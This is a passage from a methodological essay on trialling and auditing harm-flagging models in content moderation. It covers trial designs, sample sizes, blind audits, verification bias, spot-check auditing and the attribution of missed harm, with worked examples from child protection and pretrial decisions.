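The immediate effect is the 15 points that flags add for reviewers who are new to them. The habituation effect is a loss of 5 points from that gain among experienced users, perhaps because they have begun to follow flags blindly or to ignore them. The sum of the two is the global effect, a gain of 10 points from using flags all the time. The skilling effect is also a loss of 5 points, because reviewers who have just lost their flags do worse than those who never had any, so a platform with these results would want a plan for days when its model is offline.

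To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some reviewers always have flags, some never do, and others start or stop using them at staggered, randomly chosen times. A 12-week trial with weekly steps has 24 different schedules, so it needs at least 24 reviewers, and the allocation Wang and Baiocchi recommend needs more. A small team that only wants to measure the global effect would do better to split its reviewers into two fixed groups.

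### How many items a trial needs

Suppose reviewers act on 6% of unflagged items, and a platform wants to detect a rise to 8% among flagged ones. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the flag has no effect, and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a rise of that size. The number of items needed for each display, or arm, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

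The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.06 and p₂ = 0.08, the part in square brackets is 0.13 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 2,550. Detecting a smaller rise, from 6% to 7%, takes about 9,500 items per arm.

This number assumes that the platform randomises each item separately. Items in the same shift tend to resemble one another, because the same people review them and the same wave of spam may run through them. If the platform randomises whole shifts, each extra item in a shift therefore adds less information. It has to multiply n by the design effect:

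1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items per shift and ρ is the correlation between items in the same shift. With 50 items per shift and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the trial needs about 5,050 items per arm.

| Items per shift | Correlation | Items per arm | Shifts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2,550 | 51 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 5,050 | 101 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 8,800 | 176 |
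| 200 | 0.02 | 12,700 | 64 |

Even a seemingly negligible correlation doubles the required size of the trial. A team can estimate its correlation from old logs before the trial starts. The analysis must also account for the shifts, or the results will look far more certain than the data support.

Changing the display usually affects how often reviewers open items more than how often they act on them, so a trial can measure the effect on openings sooner. Detecting a rise in openings from 20% to 30% takes about 290 items per arm, before adjusting for the design effect. A platform could learn within days that a flag attracts attention but need months to learn whether it changes the number of removals.

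The formula counts only items that the display could affect. If one post in ten scores above the threshold, a platform needs about 25,500 incoming posts per arm to get 2,550 that could carry a flag.

### A trial in child protection

The most informative field trial comes from a county in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which families reported to a hotline they should investigate, and who chose about 30% of them. For families that the researchers selected at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. For the other families, the screen showed no score, and the team discussed the report as usual.

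The score summarised the family's history with the agency, which workers could already look up. It did not reflect the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Grimon and Mills randomised households because one decision covers every child in a home. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. If each new report had triggered a new assignment, families with many reports would have become more and more likely to have had a score at some point, and the comparison group would have disappeared.

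Children whose families had a score available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions with an injury, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% fewer to 2% more (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most of the alternative indices they tried gave similar results, though the evidence was weaker when they counted visits.

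The teams did not investigate more families when they had scores. One estimate of the change in the investigation rate was 0.1 percentage points, plus or minus about 4. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often either. An auditor who looked only at the number of actions, or at how often workers followed the score, would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The scores seem to have changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had scores, compared with 6% when it didn't. They didn't normally see the score themselves, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder. Children the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat less harm afterwards when the team had scores, though this result was weaker.

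Workers therefore appear to have used the score as a prompt to think about the family rather than as an instruction. Their notes mentioned siblings or custody in about 63% of cases with a score available and 59% without. They also mentioned timing, such as whether a problem was new, more often when a score was available. The benefits came mainly in complicated cases, including those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. Following the score more closely might not have helped, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score and rules out others. The agency had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

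Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, influenced workers only by reminding them to consider the family's history. A further trial could test this by giving some teams a written reminder with no score.

A platform also can't learn from the trial which colour or order to use, because the trial varied only access to the score. Every team with access saw the same screen, which gave most prominence to the highest score in the household. The teams discussed every referral they received, with or without a score, so a referral's chance of being examined was about 100% in both groups. The benefit must therefore have come mainly from better judgement. A flag in a long list may instead work mostly by changing which items reviewers open.

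Grimon and Mills looked for interference by testing whether families without scores fared worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign of it in investigations, discussion time or later harm, but the estimates were imprecise. If workers learned something from the tool and applied it to families without scores, the trial would understate the tool's benefit.

The random assignment went wrong in ways that a platform could easily repeat. Software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills had to leave out. An attempted repair then assigned siblings separately if the agency had no mother on record, and moved the whole family into the group with scores if any sibling landed there. A family of three such siblings had a one in eight chance of staying in the comparison group instead of one in two. The researchers could correct for these unequal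 odds because they knew how the faulty rule worked. A platform should save each assignment permanently and check the proportions in each arm during the first week.

### Comparing people, algorithms and both together

A trial that shows or hides a score can also provide evidence on whether people are needed at all. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports one such trial, the Wisconsin experiment that supplied Raji and Liu's data. A judge in Dane County, deciding whether to release defendants before trial, saw risk scores and a recommendation for even-numbered cases only.

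Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a way to use such a trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. They assess each decision against what the defendant would have done if released, which nobody knows for the people the judge detained.

Randomisation gets around much of the problem. Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in each arm:

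| Outcome | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, committed a new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Released, committed no new crime | 600 | 610 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 250 | 260 |

Both arms contain about the same number of people who would commit a crime if released. If the judge released 20 fewer of them with the scores, the judge must have detained 20 more. Likewise, releasing 10 more people who committed no crime means detaining 10 fewer people who would have committed none. The scores therefore improved both kinds of decision in this example, even though nobody can tell which of the detained people would have offended.

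The algorithm alone is harder to assess, because it would have released some people whom the judge detained in both arms. Their outcomes are missing, so the method gives a range instead of a single figure. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, in their data, replacing the judge with the risk score or with a large language model would have made classifications worse. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial, in Utah, to assess and improve the same pretrial instrument.

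Grimon and Mills similarly compared child protection workers who saw scores with a hypothetical algorithm that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where an outcome was missing, they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the workers still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

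A content platform can make this comparison more easily, because it can ask people to label removed posts blind. It would need to run the model on every post and save the score, even when the reviewer doesn't see it.

The Wisconsin trial is a weaker guide to how people respond to scores, because it had only one judge. Someone who sees scores on half their cases may ignore them to stay consistent, or may apply what they have learned from them to the other half. Imai and colleagues tested whether the scores in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no evidence that they did. Raji and Liu object that the test changed only the order of the cases. The judge saw scores on half of them whatever the order, so the test couldn't detect an effect that depended on how many cases had scores. To detect one, the trial would have needed several judges who saw scores on different shares of their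 cases.

### Withholding a flag from a harmful item

A platform has to leave some items without a flag to measure what the flag does, and some of those items will be harmful. This is easiest to justify before launch, when nobody knows whether the flag helps. In the Colorado trial, families without a score went through the same process as before, and the agency made the tool available for all families once the trial ended. If reviewers already rely on flags, withholding them removes a protection that may be working.

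A team can estimate in advance how many actions the trial will prevent. If a flag raises the action rate from 6% to 8%, withholding it from 2,550 items means about 51 fewer actions. Some of those actions would have been mistakes, so some harmless users would benefit. The other items are harmful and stay up because of the trial, and how much that matters depends on what they are. Leaving up fifty credible threats would be unacceptable, though a team might accept fifty adverts for fake sunglasses for the sake of a better tool.

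For that reason, a trial should exclude the most severe categories and usually the highest scores. Varying the threshold confines the risk to borderline items. The platform could also flag random items just below the threshold and keep all existing flags. That avoids missing harm that the current tool would catch, but it exposes more harmless users to scrutiny and takes reviewers' time from other items.

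A second review can limit how long harm lasts. The first reviewer decides without the flag, the log records the decision, and another person then checks every item in the withheld group within a few hours. The measurement stays valid as long as the first reviewer doesn't know which items will be checked. However, the second review takes staff time, and a threat can cause harm before the second reviewer sees it.

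The workers in Colorado knew that the screen would hide scores for some families at random. Telling content reviewers that some flags will be hidden at random is more honest than saying nothing, and it may stop them from treating an unflagged post as proven safe. That caution could also make the flag's measured effect smaller than in normal use. A platform that says nothing lets its staff trust a signal it has deliberately made less reliable, and they may take the blame for harmful posts they miss.

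## Measuring the model's own errors

Regression discontinuity and randomised trials measure the effect of displaying a given set of scores, but not how often those scores are wrong. Many teams would estimate that error rate from the thousands of human decisions in their review logs. This can bias the estimate, because the display influenced which items reviewers opened and may have influenced their decisions too.

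### What the review log gets wrong

In the worked example, the model flagged 300 of the 400 harmful posts, a recall of 75%. Reviewers caught 247 harmful posts, 243 of which the model had flagged. A team that counts only the harm its reviewers caught would therefore estimate the model's recall at 98%. That estimate leaves out almost all of the 100 harmful posts the model missed, because reviewers opened only five of them.

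The precision estimate is wrong for another reason. Reviewers opened 900 of the 1,000 flagged posts and acted on 306, which suggests a precision of 34%, but the true figure is 30%. They sanctioned 63 harmless flagged posts, perhaps because of the flag, and the log counts each one as a correct flag. Dividing by all 1,000 flags gives 31%, which is close only because the 63 wrongful sanctions happen to nearly cancel out the 57 harmful flagged posts that reviewers never opened or let through.

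The gaps in the log are an example of selective labels, where true outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to act on or check. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this in bail decisions like those in the Wisconsin trial. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that a model would have refused, the company could test the model's decision against the repayment record, but it had no such record for applications the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

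In such cases an auditor can calculate a best and a worst case by assuming that the unknown outcomes all went one way, then the other. In the worked example, reviewers left 8,650 posts unopened. Even if the auditor knew whether each opened post was harmful, the model's recall could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates outcomes that a decision can change, such as a patient's recovery, from labels that it can't. A platform's decision doesn't change whether a comment contains a threat, so the platform, unlike a bank or a court, can still label the cases it has already decided.

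### The same problem in medicine

Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients who test positive, but for few of those who test negative. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients:

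| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found disease | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated total with disease | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, an apparent sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%. For each scan result, the standard correction divides the number of cases found by the share of patients with that result who had a biopsy. That gives 50 ÷ 0.75 = 67 cases with an abnormal scan and 5 ÷ 0.10 = 50 with a normal one, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. The correction raises specificity, the share of healthy patients with a normal scan, from 58% to 91%.

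Applying this correction to an old review log can change the recall estimate from far too high to far too low. In the worked example, reviewers opened 90% of flagged posts and acted on 306, and opened 5% of unflagged posts and acted on 22. Dividing each count by the share of posts opened gives 340 harmful posts with a flag and 440 without one, so the estimated recall is 44%. This is too low because 18 of the 22 unflagged posts that reviewers acted on were harmless, and dividing 18 by 0.05 adds 360 harmful posts that don't exist to the estimate.

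The correction works only if the checks are accurate and the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones with the same test result. Statisticians call the second condition "missing at random", and newer corrections, such as those in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), also rely on it. Reviewers break that condition when they choose which unflagged posts to check by how alarming the titles look, and reweighting cannot account for posts that a filter hides.

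### A blind audit, step by step

A blind audit replaces the log with a sample that the auditor controls:

1. Write a definition of harm that settles the difficult cases in advance, such as satire or a slur in a quotation.
2. Sort all items into groups by score. Include items that a filter hides, items that reviewers have removed and items that the model failed to score.
3. Draw a random sample from every group and record each item's chance of selection.
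4. Remove the score, the colour, the queue position and any trace of earlier decisions. Shuffle flagged and unflagged items together.
5. Have at least two people label each item independently, with "can't tell" as a permitted answer. Keep their original answers even if a third person settles the disagreements.
6. Weight each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so that an item with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten.
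7. Report the estimates with their margins of error.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a similar procedure to check a language model that had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. The labels were meant for measuring how pay differs between the two groups, so the readers checking them had to work without seeing the salary. The first 200 adverts accidentally tested the effect of this blinding, because one person had read them with the salary visible and later reread them without it. The person's "remote" labels rose with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. Farahat calls this suggestive, since 200 adverts are too few to settle it. A red flag gives a reviewer a much more direct hint than a salary does.

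Blinding can also remove too much. Farahat's first version deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, which in 6 to 12% of adverts also removed information about whether the job was remote. Deleting only the amounts solved the problem. A moderation audit can similarly hide the model's written reason and the removal notice but keep the thread that a reply belongs to. An account's history is harder to handle because reviewers may need it to judge a post, but earlier flags may have caused the sanctions listed in it.

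A platform also needs to check flagged and unflagged items to the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when patients with positive results get a better reference test than those with negative results. In one study of a lung scan, 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the definitive test, and the researchers used other evidence for the remaining 74. A platform makes this mistake if specialists label the flagged posts while contractors skim the rest.

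### How much harm did the model miss?

Suppose an auditor labels a random 900 of the 9,000 unflagged posts and finds 10 harmful ones. The sample is a tenth of the unflagged posts, so the model missed an estimated 100 harmful posts in total. If a separate audit has established that 300 flagged posts are harmful, the model's estimated recall is 300 ÷ 400, or 75%.

The margin of error is wide. The usual formula puts the share of harmful posts at 1.1%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, which means roughly 40 to 160 missed posts and a recall of about 65% to 89%. That formula is unreliable when an audit finds so few cases. An exact method suited to small counts gives about 48 to 183 missed posts and a recall of 62% to 86%.

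The number of harmful posts found in the unflagged pile matters more than the number of posts labelled. In the screening example of Cronin and Vickers, 40 patients with normal scans had a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two of them had the disease, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did. Cronin and Vickers also calculated that one missed case among the 435 participants in a published study of a cervical cancer test would have lowered its reported sensitivity from 100% to 70%. By contrast, in a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the result by only about 3 points.

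An audit that finds no harmful posts doesn't show that the classifier has perfect recall. By a common rule of thumb, the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. Farahat's largest group of unflagged adverts contained 28,500, and none of the 336 that the readers checked was remote. The upper limit is therefore 0.9%, so the group could still contain about 250 remote jobs.

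Lawyers face the same task when they use software to find relevant documents before a trial. They sample the documents the software discarded to estimate what share are relevant, which they call "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and that the field developed an "odd fixation" on that number.

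However, a model can have low elusion and still miss much of the harm. In the worked example, elusion is 1.1%, but the model missed a quarter of the harmful posts. If the flags had caught only 20 harmful posts instead of 300, with the same number missed, elusion would still be 1.1% but recall would be 17%.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly criticises consultants for quoting samples of 385 or 2,400 documents as if the usual margin of error applied to recall, when the margin for recall is several times larger. In the worked example, a random sample of 385 of the 10,000 posts would give a margin of 5 points for a share of all posts. But only about 15 of the 385 would be harmful, and recall depends on those 15 alone, so its margin is about 22 points. A sample of 2,400 posts would give a margin of 2 points for a share of all posts and about 9 points for recall.

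### Where to spend the labelling budget

Most teams that check a model read a sample of the items it flagged. This is the easiest way to find errors, and it measures precision. Farahat's model would have passed this check easily, because about 95% of the jobs it labelled as remote were remote according to the advert. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote.

The model tended to catch short adverts that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, in the middle or near the end. Better-paid jobs had longer adverts, so within groups of similar jobs, the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. A harm classifier could likewise miss a threat in the last line of a long post, so an auditor should read the missed items for patterns as well as count them.

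The table shows what 1,000 blind labels would achieve in the worked example, depending on how the team divides them. The margins come from standard approximations.

| Flagged posts labelled | Unflagged posts labelled | Margin for precision | Margin for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | ±3 points | ±35 points |
| 500 | 500 | ±4 points | ±16 points |
| 140 | 860 | ±8 points | ±13 points |

The split in the last row is best for estimating recall. If the team also needs to estimate precision, it can split the sample equally with little loss of accuracy on recall. The first row is closest to common practice. Its ±35 is only a rough guide, because 100 unflagged posts would typically include one harmful post or none.

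Grouping the unflagged items by score before sampling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. Neyman allocation, a 1934 rule that Farahat uses, makes each group's sample size proportional to the number of items in the group multiplied by the standard deviation of their labels. For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of the group's items that are harmful.

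Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged posts score just below the threshold and 80 of them are harmful, while the other 8,000 score lower and include 20 harmful ones. With 900 labels to assign, Neyman allocation puts about 360 in the first group and 540 in the second. The margin of error on the number of missed harmful posts is then about ±44, compared with ±62 for a simple random sample of the same size. Matching ±44 with simple random sampling would take about twice as many labels.

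These samples need to be weighted. If the auditor finds 29 harmful posts in the first group and 1 in the second, each of the 29 counts as 2.8 posts and the other as 14.8, for a total of about 95. Without weights, the estimate from 30 harmful posts in 900 would be 300 missed posts, about three times the weighted estimate.

A team doesn't know in advance how harm is distributed, so Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 items from all groups, followed by a second, larger sample based on the pilot's results. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, the formula would assign that group no further labels, even though the team knows least about such groups. Farahat avoids this by using the upper limit from the rule of three instead of zero.

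Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. Having the model score more items doesn't narrow it. If the rates stay the same, 900 labels measure recall about as precisely on a platform with 10 million posts as on one with 10,000.

Choosing between two models can require less labelling than measuring either of them. D'Amour points out that a model, unlike a loan officer, can process old cases again, so a team can run both models on the same posts. Harmful posts that both models flag, or that both miss, don't affect which one catches more, so the team only has to label a sample of the posts on which the models disagree.

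### Spot-checks as part of daily review

A yearly audit won't detect a model that gets worse between audits. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous auditing. A person checks every decision the system makes with low confidence, plus a small random share of the rest. The method adjusts the confidence threshold to keep the share of errors that nobody checks near a chosen target.

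Applied to moderation, reviewers would read every post that the model finds suspicious and spot-check, say, 5% of those it would let through. Each harmful post found by a spot-check stands for 20. For each harmful post that a reviewer finds, the threshold moves by:

step size × (1 − π − α) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that someone would check a given post, and α is the target share of harmful posts that go unchecked. With a target of 10%, a harmful post found by a spot-check (π = 0.05) moves the threshold 17 steps, so reviewers read more. One found in the fully reviewed group (π = 1) moves it back a tenth of a step.

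Gibbs and colleagues tested three versions on human-rated chatbot responses to unsafe requests. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes was the confidence score. On a set of 7,040 responses, the share of unsafe responses that went unchecked stayed close to the target. On a second set of 1,361, which included prompts disguised to fool automated judges, that share slightly exceeded the target for two of the three versions.

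Unsafe responses made up 30% of the first set and 21% of the second, compared with 4% in the worked example. This matters because the method's guarantee weakens when harm is rare. For the simplest version, the gap between the target and the expected share is at most (1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check rate) ÷ number of harmful posts. With a step size of 0.01 and a spot-check rate of 5%, that is 120 divided by the number of harmful posts. The gap could be as large as 30 percentage points after 400 harmful posts, and the limit falls to 1 point only after 12,000.

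The spot-checks are useful even without the moving threshold. Reviewers in the worked example already open 450 of the 9,000 unflagged posts, or 5%. If the tool picked those 450 at random and mixed them, unmarked, into other work, the platform would get a running estimate of missed harm for the same amount of reading. But it would lose any benefit from reviewers' hunches about which unflagged posts to open. Reviewers must not be able to tell which posts are spot-checks, because they would then know that the model had scored those posts low.

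### When the blind labels are wrong

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the person checking is always right, which they list as a limitation. Labellers working blind still make mistakes, lack the context that participants in a conversation have, and apply different ideas of what counts as harm, so their labels aren't the truth. Farahat's two readers, a person and a language model, agreed on whether a job was remote for only 67 to 73% of adverts, and that is a simpler question than whether a joke is harassment.

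When harm is rare, even careful labellers can distort the model's measured recall. Suppose they recognise 90% of harmful posts and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones as harmful. Among the unflagged posts, they would find 90 of the 100 harmful ones and add 89 harmless ones. Among the flagged posts, they would mark 277 as harmful. The model's recall would then appear to be 61% instead of 75%.

If the team knows the labellers' error rates, for example from posts whose answers a panel has settled, it can use the same correction as for trust in a queue's ranking. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share marked harmful, then divides the result by the recognition rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives the correct figure of 100 missed posts from the 179 marked. But if the team believes the false-alarm rate is 1.5% when it is 1%, the estimate falls to about 50. A safer method is to have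 another person check every unflagged post that a labeller marks as harmful. Labellers also tend to miss a larger share of harmful posts when such posts are rare, which is another reason to mix flagged posts into the batch.

A language model can serve as a cheap second labeller, as one did for Farahat. A person checked a random sample of 38 adverts that the model had labelled "not remote" or "no information" and overturned none of its decisions that mattered. By the rule of three, the model's error rate on such adverts could still be nearly 8%. A language model and the classifier may also misread the same sarcasm or coded language, in which case their agreement would hide the error.

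Agreement between people has a similar weakness. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, suggest training models on experts' decisions where the experts are consistent, but warn that consistency may come from shared mistakes or bias. For example, two labellers who misread a dialect in the same way will agree on the wrong label.

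Some disagreements are about the definition, so more labelling cannot reveal a correct answer. Farahat coded adverts with no information about location as "undetermined" and reported the results under two assumptions about them. A platform can do the same with disputed posts.

Suppose that in the sample of 900 unflagged posts, both labellers call 6 harmful and they disagree about 8 more, 4 of which a third person rules harmful. The headline figure is then 10, but a strict definition gives 6 and a broad one gives 14. The flagged pile contains disputed posts too, so each definition has to apply to both piles:

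| Definition | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, unflagged (estimated) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: both labellers agree | 250 | 60 | 81% |
| Third person decides | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Broad: either labeller says so | 350 | 140 | 71% |

Sampling error in the unflagged pile widens the full range to about 60% to 92%. It contributes more to the range than the choice of definition does, so labelling more unflagged items would help. If the definitions had contributed more, the team would need a clearer policy on harm instead.

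### Why "was removed" is a poor substitute for "was harmful"

Blind labels are imperfect and expensive, so teams are often tempted to treat past removals as the truth. Guerdan and colleagues call this a proxy label, an observed outcome that stands in for the one people care about. They recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment in which people imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what would still worry them about it. In the worked example, a perfect predictor of removals would flag about 81 harmless posts and miss 153 harmful ones.

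Removals also favour the model that was in use when reviewers made them. Suppose a new model flags all 400 harmful posts and nothing else. Measured against the 328 posts that reviewers removed under the old flags, the two models compare as follows:

| | Old model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 75% | 100% |
| Apparent recall, from removals | 93% | 75% |
| True precision | 30% | 100% |
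| Apparent precision, from removals | 31% | 62% |

The perfect model appears to have lower recall than the one it would replace. Its measured recall excludes the harmful posts that reviewers never opened, and the harmless posts that they removed by mistake count as misses. Training the next model on these removals would reproduce the same errors.

Other proxies can be right whenever they indicate harm and still miss much of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe child-protection tools that predict whether an agency will place a child in foster care, although hotline staff need to judge whether the child is at risk. Many children at risk can be helped at home, so the proxy can miss them. On a platform, posts whose removal was upheld on appeal are probably harmful in most cases, but this proxy misses harmful posts that nobody removed.

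Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with several different proxies. If high scores correlate with blind labels, user reports and failed appeals, that is stronger evidence for the model than a correlation with any one of them. Reports and appeals should be interpreted carefully, though, because the display can influence them too.

Keeping blind labels and reviewers' actions in separate fields prevents later users from confusing them. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives consensus recommendations that the makers of health datasets record who chose the labels and how they produced them, and mark any labels that depend on proxies or individual discretion. A moderation log should also record whether the person who labelled a post could see its flag.

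## Dividing missed harm between model, display and reviewer

Once a blind audit has estimated how many posts are harmful, a team can combine that figure with its log of openings and actions to work out where it loses them. In the worked example, reviewers catch 247 of the 400 harmful posts and miss 153:

| What happened to the post | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|
| Unflagged, and nobody opened it | 95 |
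| Flagged, but nobody opened it | 30 |
| Flagged and opened, but the reviewer let it through | 27 |
| Unflagged and opened, but the reviewer let it through | 1 |

Reviewers missed each of the 95 posts because the model scored it too low and nobody opened it. If the model had flagged these posts, reviewers would have caught about 77 of them at their usual rates (95 × 0.90 × 0.90). If reviewers had opened them without a flag, they would have caught 76 (95 × 0.80). Either change would have caught most of the posts, so the count can't show which failure was the cause. It therefore doesn't support a split that blames the model for the 95, the display for the 30 and the reviewers for the 28.

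### Repairing one cause at a time

A causal division compares the present system with versions that each remove one cause of missed harm. A perfect model here flags all 400 harmful posts and nothing else. Unless the table gives other rates, reviewers open 90% of flagged posts and 5% of unflagged ones, as they do now.

| | Posts opened | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
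| Present system | 1,350 | 247 | about 81 |
| Perfect model, same habits | 840 | 324 | about 19 |
| Same model, every post opened | 10,000 | 350 | about 426 |
| Perfect model, every post opened | 10,000 | 360 | about 384 |

The two repairs together recover 113 posts. Separately, the perfect model recovers 77 and opening everything recovers 103, which adds up to 180, more than the platform missed.

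Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide cases of a disease between risk factors. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, explain that removing either of a person's two risk factors may have prevented the disease, so separate estimates count that person twice. They describe a study of a childhood brain tumour in which birthweight appeared to account for 56% of cases and the mother's consumption of processed meat for 52%, after adjustment for each other. Together the two accounted for 79%.

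Making the repairs in sequence avoids the double counting, but each cause's share then depends on the order:

| Order of repair | Recovered by the model | Recovered by opening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 77 | 36 | 113 |
| Opening first | 10 | 103 | 113 |
| Average of the two orders | 43.5 | 69.5 | 113 |

The model's contribution falls from 77 to 10 because reviewers who open everything already find most of the posts it missed. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) shows that the order in which the causes are removed changes their individual shares but not the total. Averaging each cause's share over all the orders gives a single figure, known in game theory as its Shapley value.

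That average is a convention for sharing credit, and no actual repair would recover 43.5 posts. A perfect model, with everything else unchanged, would recover 77. Mason and Tu quote a related criticism by Rowe and colleagues, who call it unrealistic to eliminate one risk factor completely while the other stays the same. No platform can buy a perfect model, so a team choosing between projects should calculate the gain from the improvement it could actually make. A model that flagged 350 of the harmful posts instead of 300, with the same reviewing habits, would recover about 39.

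### If reviewers change their habits

These figures assume that reviewers will keep treating flagged and unflagged posts as they do now. Ferguson and colleagues give a medical example of why this assumption may fail. A change in diet can prevent some strokes and lower blood pressure, which affects what a later blood-pressure treatment can achieve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses caused by relying on AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart, but notes that trying to reduce one will probably affect the other.

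In the example, reviewers who learned that every flag was right might open all the flagged posts and stop checking the rest. Opening all 10,000 posts would lower the share of harmful posts among those opened from 20% to 4%, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

Suppose that, with the present model, reviewers who read everything acted on 80% of flagged harmful posts instead of 90%, and on 70% of unflagged ones instead of 80%. They would catch 310 harmful posts instead of 350. If they still acted on 90% with a perfect model, the average shares would become 63.5 for the model and 49.5 for opening. A ten-point drop in the rates at which reviewers act is therefore enough to reverse which cause looks larger.

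### Adding the reviewer's judgement

Even with a perfect model and every post opened, reviewers would miss 40 harmful posts, because they let through 10% of the flagged ones they read. A third repair, perfect judgement, would have reviewers act on every harmful post they open. The three repairs can be made in six different orders, and the order matters because, as *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* explains, a cause's contribution can depend on which others come first.

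| Cause repaired | Fewest posts recovered | Most posts recovered | Average over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 85 | 41.5 |
| Opening | 36 | 125 | 74.5 |
| Judgement | 28 | 50 | 37 |

The averages add up to all 153 missed posts, but the ranges are more informative. The model's contribution is zero when it is corrected last, because reviewers who read everything and recognise all harm don't need a model. Its contribution reaches 85 posts when reviewers' judgement is already perfect but they still leave most unflagged posts unopened.

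Better judgement does little for posts that nobody opens. Demidont (2026), in *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, models appeals against automated decisions as a series of stages that a person must pass. Removing one stage raises the chance of success by:

gain = P × (1 ÷ p − 1)

An unflagged harmful post has a 5% chance of being opened and, once opened, an 80% chance of being sanctioned, so its overall chance of a sanction is 4%. Reviewers therefore miss 96 of every 100 such posts. Training them to judge perfectly would recover only one of the 96, while having them open every post would recover 76.

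Demidont also calculates Shapley values and describes them as an allocation under the model, "not as a causal claim". The same caution applies here because the averages depend on which repairs the team chose to compare.

### Separating the display from the staff's capacity

Opening every post would require reviewers to read more than seven times as much as they do now. The 69.5 posts that the two-way average assigns to opening therefore reflect both the display and a shortage of reviewers. To isolate the display's effect, the comparison has to hold the number of posts opened at 1,350.

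In the earlier comparison with randomly chosen openings, reviewers without flags caught about 43 harmful posts instead of 247. Splitting both totals at the threshold shows where the flags help and where they hurt:

| Harmful posts caught | With flags | Without flags, same number of openings |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 300 the model flags | 243 | about 32 |
| Among the 100 it does not flag | 4 | about 11 |
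| Total | 247 | about 43 |

With the flags, reviewers catch about 211 more harmful posts among those with high scores and about 7 fewer among those with low scores. They miss 96 unflagged harmful posts, about 89 of which they would have missed without any flags.

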